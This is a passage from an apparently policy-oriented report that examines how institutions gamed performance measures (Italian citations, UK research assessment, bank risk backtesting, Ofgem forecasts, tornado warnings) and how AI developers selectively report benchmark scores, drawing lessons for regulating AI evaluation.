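| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Average of all 11 countries | 1.24 | 3.98 |

Italy's inwardness reached 30.7% in 2016, and after 2008 it rose more than any other country's in 23 of 27 research fields. If it had risen only as fast as Germany's or the average, and foreign citations had stayed the same, Italian papers from 2016 would have had roughly 4% to 6% fewer citations. That difference is small nationally, but it could matter a great deal to a candidate just below a pass mark.

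International collaboration also raises inwardness, because when a paper has Italian and French authors, later citations from either country count as domestic for both. But collaboration did not rise unusually in Italy. Another possible explanation is that Italian researchers began to specialise in narrower topics. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but they consider it implausible because it would have had to happen in most fields at once, only in Italy, just as the rules changed. Inwardness began to rise slightly before the rules took effect, which they attribute to new papers citing older ones.

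National figures can't show which scientists were gaming the system, but two studies cited by Baccini and colleagues give more specific evidence. Seeber and colleagues found that self-citation rose significantly among scientists who needed to clear the pass marks. Scarpa and colleagues found an unusual peak in self-citation in engineering in 2013, during the second round of qualification.

In Times Higher Education, Baccini and colleagues called Italy's sharp rise in citation impact essentially a mirage. They also quoted a much more favourable official report from 2018, which credited the use of multiple indicators with helping universities converge on higher standards.

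Candidates still had an incentive to inflate citations, despite the three separate measures and the committee, because they had to reach the pass marks before the committee would consider them. A regulator would create the same problem if it required AI models to reach a certain benchmark score before sending them to expert reviewers.

### Cash for papers in *Science*

Some institutions in China, South Korea and Turkey paid researchers cash bonuses for papers in prestigious journals. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) used submissions to *Science* from 2000 to 2009 to compare these bonuses with other incentives, such as tying departments' funding to publications. The bonuses increased submissions but had no effect on publication success, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011).

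The bonuses evidently led researchers to submit to *Science* more often, and the journal's editors and reviewers had to handle the extra submissions. *Science* is unusually selective, so the same bonus might have led to more publications in a less selective journal. China moved away from such rewards in 2020.

### How British experts' grades become money

Britain has assessed its universities' research since 1986, now through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Universities choose work to submit, and panels made up mainly of senior academics grade it from four stars (world-leading) down to unclassified. In 2021 the panels reviewed 185,594 research outputs, such as articles and books, and 6,781 case studies of research that had benefits outside academia, according to the consultancy Technopolis.

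The funding formula for England appears in UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide*. Each subject at each university receives money in proportion to

$$(4p_4 + p_3) \times \text{staff} \times \text{cost weight} \times \text{London weight}$$

where $p_4$ and $p_3$ are the shares of its work with four and three stars. Work with two stars or fewer earns nothing. Laboratory subjects have a cost weight of 1.6, and universities outside London have a London weight of 1. The calculation is separate for outputs (60% of the money), impact (25%) and research environment (15%).

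Suppose a laboratory department outside London has 40 staff, with 40% of its work graded four stars and 45% graded three. Its total is (1.6 + 0.45) × 40 × 1.6 = 131.2. If another 5% of its work moved from three stars to four, the total would rise to 140.8 and the department would get about 7% more money. Because the budget is fixed, other departments would get less. About £1.3 billion a year in England depends on these grades and staff numbers, according to UKRI's *QR funding and the REF*.

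Radcliffe explains in *The history and future of QR funding for research* that, before 2008, each department received one of seven overall ratings and only the top three brought any funding. A department that submitted one weak researcher too many could lose all of this funding for seven years, so universities modelled different submissions to find the safest one. Since 2008, departments have received a profile showing how much of their work earned each grade. A paper at the boundary between two grades can still gain or lose a lot of value, but it no longer decides the whole department's funding.

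### Choosing people, papers and dates

Emmett and Piotrowski (2026), both REF staff, told universities in *REF 2029 Town Hall* that the link to funding "inevitably drives behaviour".

Until 2014, universities could leave out researchers whose work was likely to get low grades. Under a formula like today's, this wouldn't increase a department's funding for outputs. If 10 of 50 researchers produce only unfunded work, leaving them out raises the funded share of the work by a quarter but cuts the staff count by a fifth, and the two effects cancel out. Leaving them out would still improve the department's average grade, which universities use to promote themselves.

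*Building on Success and Learning from Experience* (2016), a review of the system led by the economist Nicholas Stern, recommended that universities submit all their research-active staff. The number submitted rose from 52,000 in 2014 to 76,000 in 2021. Universities still had some discretion because they had to identify which staff had significant responsibility for research.

Universities also hired researchers for their past work. As Coe explains, in 2014 all of a researcher's eligible work counted for whichever university employed them on a set date, so a university could hire someone shortly beforehand and claim papers written elsewhere. Stern proposed that the work should no longer move with the researcher. Social Science Space objected that if people had to change jobs just before an assessment, four or five years of their work could lose its value to employers.

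The 2021 rules let an author's old and new universities both claim the work. For the next exercise, guidance from REF 2029 (2025) generally requires a university to have employed an author for at least 12 months, on at least a fifth of full-time hours. The employment must fall before or at the time of publication, with an exception for books and other long projects.

The new rules also require each department to submit 2.5 outputs per full-time member of research staff, but no individual has to contribute any. A department of 40 must therefore submit 100 outputs, which could all come from a few leading researchers. To discourage this, the guidance expects no more than five outputs per person, which would mean at least 20 contributors, and requires departments that go over five to explain why.

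Deadlines affect when researchers publish and possibly what they work on. In *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues examined almost 3.6 million publications by UK researchers. Papers published just before an assessment deadline received substantially fewer citations and appeared in less influential journals, and this pattern reversed abruptly after the deadline. Times Higher Education's *REF cycles 'force academics to rush out poorer quality research'* (2018) reported that an earlier version of the study found 35% more publications before the deadline and 12% fewer citations.

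Queen Mary University of London reports that the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent outside the UK, which strengthens the case that the deadlines caused the pattern. But researchers may finish quick projects before a deadline and ambitious ones after it, so the pattern alone doesn't show that research was worse over the whole cycle.

### What the British system costs

The 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF) cost an estimated £471 million, according to UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*. Universities spent £430 million of this on preparing submissions, while panel members' time cost £24 million, or at most about £125 for each output or case study. Times Higher Education's *Universities spent average £3 million each on 2021 REF* reports that subject units within universities accounted for £284 million, most of it for the time senior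 academics spent choosing researchers, papers and examples of impact.

The exercise's total cost was 3% to 4% of the funding that depended on the results, compared with about 12% for grants awarded project by project. However, the average cost per university rose from about £1 million in 2008 to £3 million in 2021, according to Wonkhe. Part of the increase came from submitting more staff, which was a remedy for one kind of gaming.

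The country's return on this money is less clear. *Research Excellence Framework significantly increases UK university output but not efficiency* (2023) summarises a study by Banal-Estañol and colleagues, which found that the system increased universities' output but not their efficiency. The summary recommends rewarding universities that do better than others on a similar path, much like the bonus rule that compares pupils with matched peers.

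### The rules for 2029

The REF team published final rules on 11 November 2026, and universities must submit their work by November 2028. The results will influence about £2 billion of UK funding a year (REF 2029, 2026). Research outputs will count for 55% of the overall result. For the first time, all four main panels have agreed on shared criteria. Guidance on audits is due in spring 2027.

The research environment section of REF 2029 has become harder to mark consistently. The original plan was a short questionnaire about demonstrable outcomes. Haldane (2026), in *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?*, reports that universities will instead write one 10,000-word statement for the whole institution and another for each subject unit. They can choose from a huge range of evidence, including staff contracts, grant success rates and bullying data, so they can easily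 select their most flattering figures. Haldane finds it hard to predict how panels will respond.

Officials are reviewing the funding formula, so the amount paid for each grade may also change. Ending payments for three-star work would give the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, about £50 million more a year, according to modelling in Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3\* outputs* (2025). Universities are therefore preparing their submissions without knowing exactly how much each grade will be worth.

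### Expert review compared with counting

Expert review seems to have prevented the easiest kinds of gaming better than counts did. A British department gains little by splitting one good paper into four weak ones, because it submits a limited number of outputs and experts read them. Universities instead gamed decisions the panels didn't control, such as whom to hire, which staff to submit and when to publish. Britain differs from Australia and Italy in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much gaming those two countries would have avoided by using panels.

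Expert judgement is also less consistent than a count. UKRI reports that in 2021 the work of people with some equality-related characteristics was less likely to be selected and less likely to receive high grades. The results varied between panels, and some groups were too small for firm conclusions. A count can also reproduce existing disadvantages, but anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, whereas if two panels disagree, it may be unclear which one was wrong.

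For AI, expert panels could judge qualities that benchmarks miss, and South Korea's AI programme already uses such panels alongside test scores. Reviewing a few developers would cost far less than reviewing 157 universities. Finding independent reviewers could be harder, because many people who understand the leading models work for the companies that build them. Panels are also slow. Britain's last two exercises were seven years apart, whereas testers can rerun a benchmark whenever a developer changes its model.

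## Evidence from organisations held to their own forecasts

Banks, energy networks and weather forecasters have made forecasts that a regulator or the public could later check against events. In banking and energy, money depended on the result. These cases are a more direct test than schools or hospitals of whether scoring forecasts keeps forecasters honest.

### How the Basel rule scores banks

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Riskier trading requires more capital, but the bank knows its own positions far better than its supervisor does. In the 1990s the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, began letting banks measure their trading risk with their own models.

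Banks forecast their value-at-risk, the daily loss they expect to exceed on 1 day in 100. A bank that reports $50 million can expect to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Each such day is a breach. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) links required capital to the number of breaches over the past year. Broadly, to find its required capital, the bank multiplies its daily figure by √10 (about 3.16) to cover ten days, then by a factor between 3 and 4 that rises with the number of breaches.

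| Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital if daily value-at-risk is $50 million | Chance of at least this many breaches with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | $474 million | – |
| 5 | 3.40 | $538 million | 10.8% |
| 6 | 3.50 | $553 million | 4.1% |
| 7 | 3.65 | $577 million | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.75 | $593 million | 0.4% |
| 9 | 3.85 | $609 million | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | $632 million | under 0.1% |

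The fifth breach adds $63 million to this bank's required capital, the sixth adds $16 million and the eleventh adds nothing. The size of a breach doesn't affect the count, although supervisors may consider it.

The Committee rejected a single pass mark because none would separate good models from bad ones. Rejecting every model with five or more breaches would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models whose forecasts are too low on 2 days in 100 instead of 1. The Committee therefore treats five to nine breaches as a warning. The bank's capital requirement normally rises, but the bank can try to show that its model is sound and the breaches were bad luck. At ten breaches, the increase is automatic.

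These probabilities assume that breaches on different days are independent. A sudden change in markets can cause several breaches for the same reason.

#### Why the penalty barely punishes

The Committee set the steps so that they would restore roughly the capital that an inaccurate model had left out. A bank that understates its risk may therefore end up holding only the capital it should have held from the start.

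Suppose the true figure is $50 million and the bank reports $40 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it should expect about eight breaches a year. Eight breaches raise its multiplier to 3.75 and its required capital to $474 million, which is the capital an honest bank with few breaches would need. Until the breaches accumulate, it needs only $379 million.

A bank can gain even more by understating its risk further, because the multiplier stops at 4. A bank that reports $30 million should expect about 20 breaches a year, yet its required capital never rises above $379 million. The formula alone can't deter this bank, so the supervisor has to investigate or withdraw permission to use the model.

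### When banks understate their risk

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. With accurate models, the banks should have averaged 0.63 breaches a quarter. They averaged 0.54, close to the expected rate, but the rate varied widely over time. The banks' forecasts were too cautious in calm years, with 0.09 breaches a quarter in 2002–2006 and 0.15 after 2009, but the rate was 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007–2009.

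Turbulent markets could explain the breaches during the crisis without any dishonesty. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks in the same quarter, and each bank with its own usual record, to see whether a bank had more breaches after its equity (shareholders' capital as a share of its assets) had fallen. A bank with low equity has more reason to understate its risk, because raising new capital is expensive for a weak bank. An honest bank shouldn't have more breaches when its equity is low, even if it starts taking more risk, because it should raise its forecast to match.

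When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average number. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and after a fall in the bank's share price. The same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more breaches in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when supervisors most needed reliable forecasts.

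The main alternative explanation is that banks with low equity also had models that adapted badly to the crisis. To address this, Begley and colleagues used the jump in the penalty at five breaches. Banks with three or four breaches in the past three quarters should have models of similar quality. But a bank with three can expect to stay below five if its next forecast is honest, so it has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank with four can expect to reach five anyway and has less to lose.

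Banks with four to eight recent breaches averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. When the comparison was restricted to banks with two to seven, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50. Strategic understatement would produce this pattern, but the higher group contains only 24 quarterly observations. Breaches also tend to cluster, so an honest bank with a slow-moving model could have several bad quarters in a row. The link with low equity, which uses 497 observations, is stronger evidence.

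Banks have many legitimate choices that can lower a forecast. For example, a model based on data from a quiet period will predict smaller losses than one that includes a crisis. Begley and colleagues found that reported risk responded less to past market volatility when a bank's equity was low. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with low equity chose less conservative modelling methods. Sizova also found evidence of underreporting in a larger sample than Begley and colleagues used.

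AI developers would have similar discretion in forecasting how often a model will behave dangerously, for instance in choosing which kinds of user to simulate. The bank evidence suggests watching a developer most closely when it is short of money, because it may then care more about getting permission to release a model now than about a penalty next year.

### What bank regulators changed

The Basel Committee later replaced value-at-risk as the main basis for trading capital with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The Basel Committee (2020) requires banks to calibrate this figure to a period of market stress, so a few quiet years no longer make trading look safe.

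Breaches still raise the capital requirement in steps. The January 2023 version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* raises the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 at five breaches and to 2.00 at ten. The multiplier starts lower than in 1996 because the risk measure has changed, but the proportional increases (13% and 33%) are almost the same.

The larger change is that each trading desk must now qualify separately to use the bank's model. A desk fails if its losses exceed its 1-in-100 forecast more than 12 times in a year, or its 1-in-40 forecast more than 30 times, and must then use a standard formula set by regulators. Regulators also check whether the daily profits and losses calculated by the model match those from the bank's own valuation of the same positions. This can reveal that a model omits important risks before they cause large losses. A day with a missing loss or forecast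 counts as a breach, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out unfavourable data.

The limit of 12 breaches is lenient. The Committee's own probability tables imply that a desk whose losses exceed its 1-in-100 forecast on 3 days in 100 would stay within the limit about 96% of the time, so catching it would depend on the other tests. If its results are normally distributed, that desk understates its risk by almost a fifth, about as much as Begley and colleagues estimated for a bank with low equity.

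Losing permission to use a model can be expensive for a bank. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026), from a trade association for the derivatives industry, estimates that proposed American rules would raise trading capital by about 30% if banks used their currently approved models where they could, and by 89% if they used only the standard formula. Losing every model would therefore raise requirements by about 45% compared with the first case. The association opposes large increases, so it has an interest in high estimates.

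The United States proposed its version in March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the standard formula would be the default and banks would need approval to use models for each desk. Bautzer and Wilkes reported in May that the proposal gave no deadline (*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

### Ofgem's menu for network companies

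Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used a scheme whose payments varied smoothly with the forecast. The companies that own gas pipes and power lines are monopolies, so Ofgem limits what they can charge. It estimates how much each company needs to spend over several years and lets the company keep part of any saving against that estimate. Each company therefore has a reason to persuade Ofgem that its costs will be high.

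The Information Quality Incentive was meant to stop companies gaining from exaggerated spending forecasts. Each company chose from a menu of terms by submitting its forecast. A company that submitted a lower forecast received a larger upfront payment and took a bigger share of any saving or overspend, but it was given a smaller spending allowance.

Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives the menu for transmission companies, which run the long-distance networks. The table shows part of it for a company whose costs Ofgem has estimated at £100 million. The entries are the company's gain or loss in millions of pounds.

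| Actual spending | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **2.50** | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 110 | −2.50 | **−2.38** | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | **−7.00** | −7.13 |
| 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | **−11.38** |

Suppose the company expects to spend £110 million and forecasts that amount. Its allowance is 75% of Ofgem's £100 million estimate plus 25% of the company's forecast, or £102.5 million. The company overspends by £7.5 million and bears 47.5% of that, or £3.56 million. An upfront payment of £1.19 million reduces its overall loss to £2.38 million.

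If it forecasts £120 million instead, its allowance rises to £105 million. It overspends by only £5 million and bears 45% of that, or £2.25 million, but it also pays £0.25 million upfront. Its total loss is £2.50 million, so exaggerating leaves it worse off. In every row, the best result is in the column where the forecast matches the spending.

The menu also rewards efficiency. A company that forecasts £110 million and then spends only £100 million gains £2.38 million instead of losing the same amount. Like Weitzman's scheme for Soviet factories, it gives the company no reason to waste money to make its forecast come true.

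#### A very small reward for honesty

For a company with a forecast of $f$ and actual spending of $a$, both in millions of pounds, the entries in the menu imply that an inaccurate forecast costs

$$0.00125\,(f-a)^2$$

compared with forecasting the spending exactly. This is a squared error, as in the Brier score, and a company that cares only about its expected payment from the menu should report the spending it expects. But a forecast that is £10 million too high costs the company just £125,000. Saving £10 million on the work itself is worth £4.75 million, 38 times as much.

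If each extra £1 million in its forecast earns a company £50,000 elsewhere, the company profits most by forecasting £20 million too high. It could gain in this way if Ofgem used the company's figures to make its own estimate. Ofgem listed companies' influence on its estimates among the menu's weaknesses.

### What the companies forecast, and why Ofgem dropped the menu

By 2018, Ofgem could compare the companies' earlier forecasts with what they then expected to spend by the end of the period. The forecasts were higher by 22% in gas distribution, 20% in electricity transmission, 10% in electricity distribution and 3% in gas transmission. Under the transmission menu, a company that forecast £120 million and spent £100 million would have lost only £500,000 by exaggerating.

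Ofgem acknowledged that part of the gap could reflect real efficiencies and better service. Unexpected savings would lower spending even if every company had forecast honestly. But an honest forecast should already include expected savings, and all four industries spent less than forecast. This suggests that companies exaggerated, but it doesn't show how much of the gap that caused. There was also no comparison group without the menu, so the menu may have improved forecasts somewhat.

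Ofgem considered a stronger menu that would have made errors four times as expensive, so a forecast £10 million too high would have cost the company £500,000. It also considered dropping the rule that mixed the company's forecast into the allowance, because the upfront payments already cancelled out the rule's effect and it mainly caused confusion. Under the stronger menu, however, even a small disagreement with Ofgem's estimate could have brought a severe upfront penalty, and Ofgem's estimate might have been the wrong one.

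Ofgem decided to abandon the menu, and the trade magazine Utility Week reported that the regulator considered it a failure. The next price controls for gas networks and electricity transmission began in April 2021, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019). In electricity distribution, the menu lasted until 2023 because it applied to an eight-year period that started in April 2015 (Ofgem, *RIIO-ED1*).

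In that period, the supplier British Gas also brought a legal challenge against an adjustment that Ofgem had made to the menu's upfront rewards and penalties. The competition authority partly agreed and cut the network companies' revenue by about £105 million, according to *Electricity distribution*, a summary by the economics consultancy Oxera. An AI regulator that published a payment formula could expect similar challenges whenever it changed the terms.

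Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 framework decision* reports that, for the next period in electricity distribution, Ofgem proposed to base each company's share of savings on the regulator's confidence in the cost estimates, and to reward ambitious, high-quality business plans separately. A company could keep more of its savings where Ofgem can estimate the costs independently. The equivalent for AI would be to give a developer's forecast less weight wherever an independent tester can measure the result.

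Companies still request more than Ofgem allows. In its 2025 decisions, Ofgem allowed 85% of the basic spending that companies requested, compared with 84% in the previous round, according to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. The 15% gap may overstate how much companies exaggerated, because Ofgem's cuts could be too deep. Ofgem changed its own view substantially during the review, having allowed only 74% in its draft decisions.

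### Forecasts that win the money

A city bidding for a rail grant can have a simpler reason to exaggerate. Suppose the government favours busier lines, so each extra 1,000 daily passengers in the forecast raises the city's expected grant by $5 million. If the city loses nothing when passenger numbers fall short, it gains most by submitting the highest forecast the government will believe.

A before-and-after study scores the forecast for a rail line by comparing it with the number of people who eventually use the line. The city has little reason to care about the score unless a bad one has consequences. The line may open many years after the funding award, when the officials who made the forecast have left. A city that rarely builds railways will also make few future applications that a bad record could harm.

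The government could hold back part of the grant until it has counted the passengers. That would give the city a reason to forecast accurately, but the city would have to finance more of the construction itself, and a city that forecast honestly could still lose money in a recession that nobody predicted.

Official budget forecasts involve a similar conflict of interest. A finance ministry that forecasts faster growth can project more tax revenue and justify more spending today, leaving a later government to deal with the deficit. Assigning the forecast to an independent panel takes it away from the people who benefit from optimism. Assigning auditors centrally did something similar for factories in Gujarat. The panel can help only if the ministry has to use the panel's forecast in the budget and the panel's members have secure appointments, so that the ministry cannot replace them with optimists.

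### Tornado warnings and the choice of what to miss

Unlike a bank or a network company, a weather forecaster can't change the outcome it predicts. The US National Weather Service has published targets for the share of tornadoes it detects, the share of its tornado warnings that are false alarms, and how long before the tornado the warning comes. *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, 2018) traces these measures to a 1993 law on government performance.

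*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes with a warning before they formed rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, then fell to about 50% in 2013–2016. For tornadoes with advance warning, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes before 2012 to 15.6 minutes afterwards. False alarms also became less common.

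Brooks and Correia separate a forecaster's skill from the amount of evidence the forecaster requires before issuing a warning. Forecasters who require more evidence issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. After 2011, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate both fell, as they would if forecasters had kept the same skill but started requiring more evidence. About three-quarters of warnings were false alarms at the time. At that level, in Brooks and Correia's model, detection falls by about two percentage points for every point taken off the false-alarm rate.

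Detection and advance notice of tornadoes probably fell in 2012 because a series of deadly tornadoes in 2011, especially one in Joplin, Missouri, led to calls for fewer false alarms. A cut in the default length of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes also contributed. By comparison, the performance of severe thunderstorm warnings, which had no similar campaign against false alarms, hardly changed that year. Differences in the strength of the tornadoes explain less than a tenth of the fall in detection.

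False alarms fell, but detection also got worse, so a manager who looked at only one of the two measures would have been misled. Brooks and Correia recommend setting goals for both together. The same trade-off applies to an AI model that must refuse dangerous requests. A developer can make the model refuse more of them by making it more cautious overall, but it will then refuse more harmless requests too, so a regulator needs to measure both kinds of error on the same version of the model.

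#### How the definition changes the score

Until October 2007, the official average warning time for tornadoes counted each tornado without an advance warning as zero minutes. By that definition, warning of 70% of tornadoes an average of 18.8 minutes ahead gives a score of about 13 minutes, and warning of 50% an average of 15.6 minutes ahead gives about 8. The official average had risen for years before 2012 even though warnings came no earlier, because forecasters warned of more tornadoes in advance.

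The old definition of detection also counted warnings issued after a tornado had formed, so the Weather Service could in principle have scored 100% by waiting to see each tornado before issuing a warning. It apparently didn't exploit this, since late warnings covered only 7% to 9% of tornadoes in most years before 2012, and Brooks and Correia found no clear change in performance when the official method changed in 2007.

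*Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024) points out that the targets also ignore a tornado's strength. Missing a weak tornado in a field can count as much as missing a violent one in a town. After 2011, detection fell most for weak tornadoes, so forecasters may have been protecting the public better than their average score indicates.

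### Comparing the three records

Ofgem's scheme and the Basel rule both tied money to forecasts, but Ofgem's came closer to the theoretical conditions for honesty. It had no pass mark, and its payments favoured an honest forecast. However, companies gained so little from honesty that a small outside benefit could outweigh it. The Basel rule involved much larger sums, but its penalties arrived late and mostly restored the missing capital. The Weather Service had no comparable financial reason to mislead, yet its published scores still changed when the public became more concerned about one kind of error.

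| Forecaster | Who measured the outcome | How the payoff changed | Could the forecaster affect the outcome? | What happened to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks under the 1996 Basel rule | The banks, from their trading results, with supervisors checking | In steps, from five breaches to ten | Yes, by changing what they traded | Forecasts were cautious in calm years, but banks with low equity appear to have understated risk |
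| British energy networks | The companies reported their spending to Ofgem | Smoothly, with a very small reward for accuracy | Yes, by spending more or less | Forecasts were 3% to 22% above expected spending, partly perhaps because of real savings |
| US National Weather Service | The Weather Service, from tornado reports | Published targets, with no payment for each forecast | No | No clear sign of dishonesty; forecasters began requiring more evidence before warning |

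## AI test scores under commercial pressure

Developers use coding scores to promote new models, and other companies use the same scores to decide what to buy, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. False figures seem rare, but developers have more room to mislead by choosing which model, benchmark or test conditions to report.

### Private trials on a public leaderboard

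Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a website where people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Academic laboratories tested none in the months the researchers checked.

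Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's ability, even if the scores all come from identical copies. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

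Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap was noise. That is true, but a developer that can publish whichever score is higher benefits from the noise. Arena argued more convincingly that this benefit fades as people vote on the released model. If the first 3,000 votes put a model's score 20 points too high and later votes are unbiased, the error falls to 10 points after 6,000 total votes and 2 points after 30,000.

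The two sides also disagree about the size of the initial benefit. Arena puts it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulation assumes the versions differ. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on it.

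New votes correct for luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing among versions that really differ. Arena considers this useful because it helps developers find the model that people like best. A government would have to decide whether it wants to pay for the answers that Arena's voters prefer.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several private versions. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including publication of every score and a limit on private versions, such as three at a time. A government could easily adopt both rules if developers had to register each version before testing it.

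### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025, an unreleased version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena leaderboard. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the version's listed name included the word "Experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But readers could not tell from the leaderboard that the result did not apply to the model they could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

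Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The original score was accurate for the model that voters saw but misleading about the released version.

Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the Meta executive in charge of generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. In January 2026 Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun was leaving on poor terms to start his own company, but his account fits what happened on Arena. His account and Meta's denial could both be true, because a developer can enter a different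 model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions.

### Developers' figures and independent results

The research group Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It tested one leading model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant differences. The table shows the seven models with developer-reported scores and a later comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The SWE-bench figures come from gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

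| Model | Benchmark | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | GPQA Diamond | 71.1% | 70.7% |
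| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% | 68% |

The GPQA results are good evidence against large false claims on that benchmark, but not against small ones, because an exaggeration of less than about 4 to 6 points in any one model's score would usually go undetected. Maverick's GPQA score was within the margin of error even though its Arena score was misleading, so a developer's accuracy on one benchmark is weak evidence of its conduct on another.

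A larger comparison found a clearer bias. *Close, But How Close?*, a project from the research fellowship programme SPAR, matched 194 scores reported by developers with independent ones in March 2026. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. The size of this gap is uncertain because an AI model did much of the matching and the project's own audit found 27 problems with the method. SPAR's *How We Built This* also calls a gap of 0.2 points typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

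Different test conditions can produce such gaps without anyone misreporting a result. gu-log attributes the gap for GPT-5.1 to the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI's o3 scored lower on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested the public version. However, Epoch AI used a different set of problems, and the released model was smaller than one that outsiders had tested before release, according to BusinessGhana. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this Chinese model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without its developer's recommended prompt.

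These explanations don't rule out bias, because a developer knows which test conditions suit its model and has a commercial reason to choose them. This could make developers' scores consistently higher than independent ones even if every reported number is accurate.

Outsiders rarely have enough information to check a reported score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Of all the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

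The problem persists with newer models. In one week around the start of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reports that the published coding scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubted that ranking because the developers gave so little information about how they ran the tests.

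### Choosing favourable benchmarks

Developers can also report accurate scores, but only on the benchmarks that favour them. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it reproduced the developer's GPQA score. The model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but performed like one released eight months earlier on CAISI's own set.

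CAISI is a US government body assessing a foreign competitor, so its choice of benchmarks also deserves scrutiny. It committed to the set in advance, which prevented it from dropping benchmarks after seeing the results. A government that allocated compute by score would need to do the same, or developers would lobby for the benchmarks they lead on.

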